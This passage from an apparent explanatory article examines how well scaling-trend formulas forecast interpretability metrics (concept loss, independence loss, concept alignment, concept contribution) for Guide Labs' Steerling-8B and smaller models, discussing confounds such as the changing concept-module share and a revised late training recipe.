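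A better fit to the small models did not guarantee a better forecast. Including size and tokens separately raised R² for the diffusion models (Steerling-8B's family) from 0.50–0.75 to 0.88–0.94. Yet the forecasts of independence loss and concept alignment got worse, and only the forecast of concept contribution improved, by a small amount.

The separate terms are more useful for explaining the trend within the sweep. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with model size, while concept alignment improved mainly with training tokens. In the family of models that predict one token at a time, size had a negligible effect on alignment. "Larger models have better-aligned concepts" would therefore be a poor summary.

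### How far the Steerling result extends

Guide Labs built the model, designed the metrics, chose the formulas and reported the forecasts together with the outcome. Its interest in a favourable result doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the paper publishes the numbers that show the opposite errors for independence loss. But this is one company's test of one model, and an outside group would be better placed to decide which formula and metrics should count.

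Three of the four metrics also correspond to training objectives. Training directly reduces concept loss and independence loss, and a further objective shrinks the remainder, which tends to raise concept contribution. These metrics unsurprisingly improve with more compute, as ordinary loss does. Concept alignment is the exception in the small models, because none of their training objectives directly connects a concept to the words that express it. It is therefore the most relevant of the four to researchers who study models without such a module, whose scores usually measure something that nobody trained for. Steerling-8B did train on such an objective, in four short phases late in its training, but its alignment score rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 during the stage that included them.

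The architecture also changes across the sweep. The concept list stays the same length at every size, so the concept module holds about 89% of the parameters in the 10-million-parameter model and about 4% in Steerling-8B. The vectors for 33,732 known concepts share 320 dimensions in the smallest model and 4,096 in Steerling-8B, so concepts might become easier to separate simply because they have more room. Madsen and colleagues say the oversized module worsens the smallest models' validation loss and steepens the trend, and it could easily do the same to the interpretability metrics. Measuring the metrics in untrained models at each size would help test this, as would repeating the sweep with a concept list that grows with the model.

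Steerling-8B also differed from the small models in more than size. After its main training on 1.2 trillion tokens, it was trained on another 150 billion with a different mixture of text, a revised penalty for overlap between known and unknown concepts, and other changes. Independence loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during this stage, so part of the favourable result came from a change in the training recipe.

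During the main training run, some metrics moved against the fitted trend. Concept alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and then declined. Independence loss stayed low for most of the run but rose sharply in the final third, to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues trace the rise to two training schedules that became harder at the same time, one hiding more of the input text and the other replacing correct concept labels with the model's own predictions. Their earlier trials with models of about 1 billion parameters had not shown the problem.
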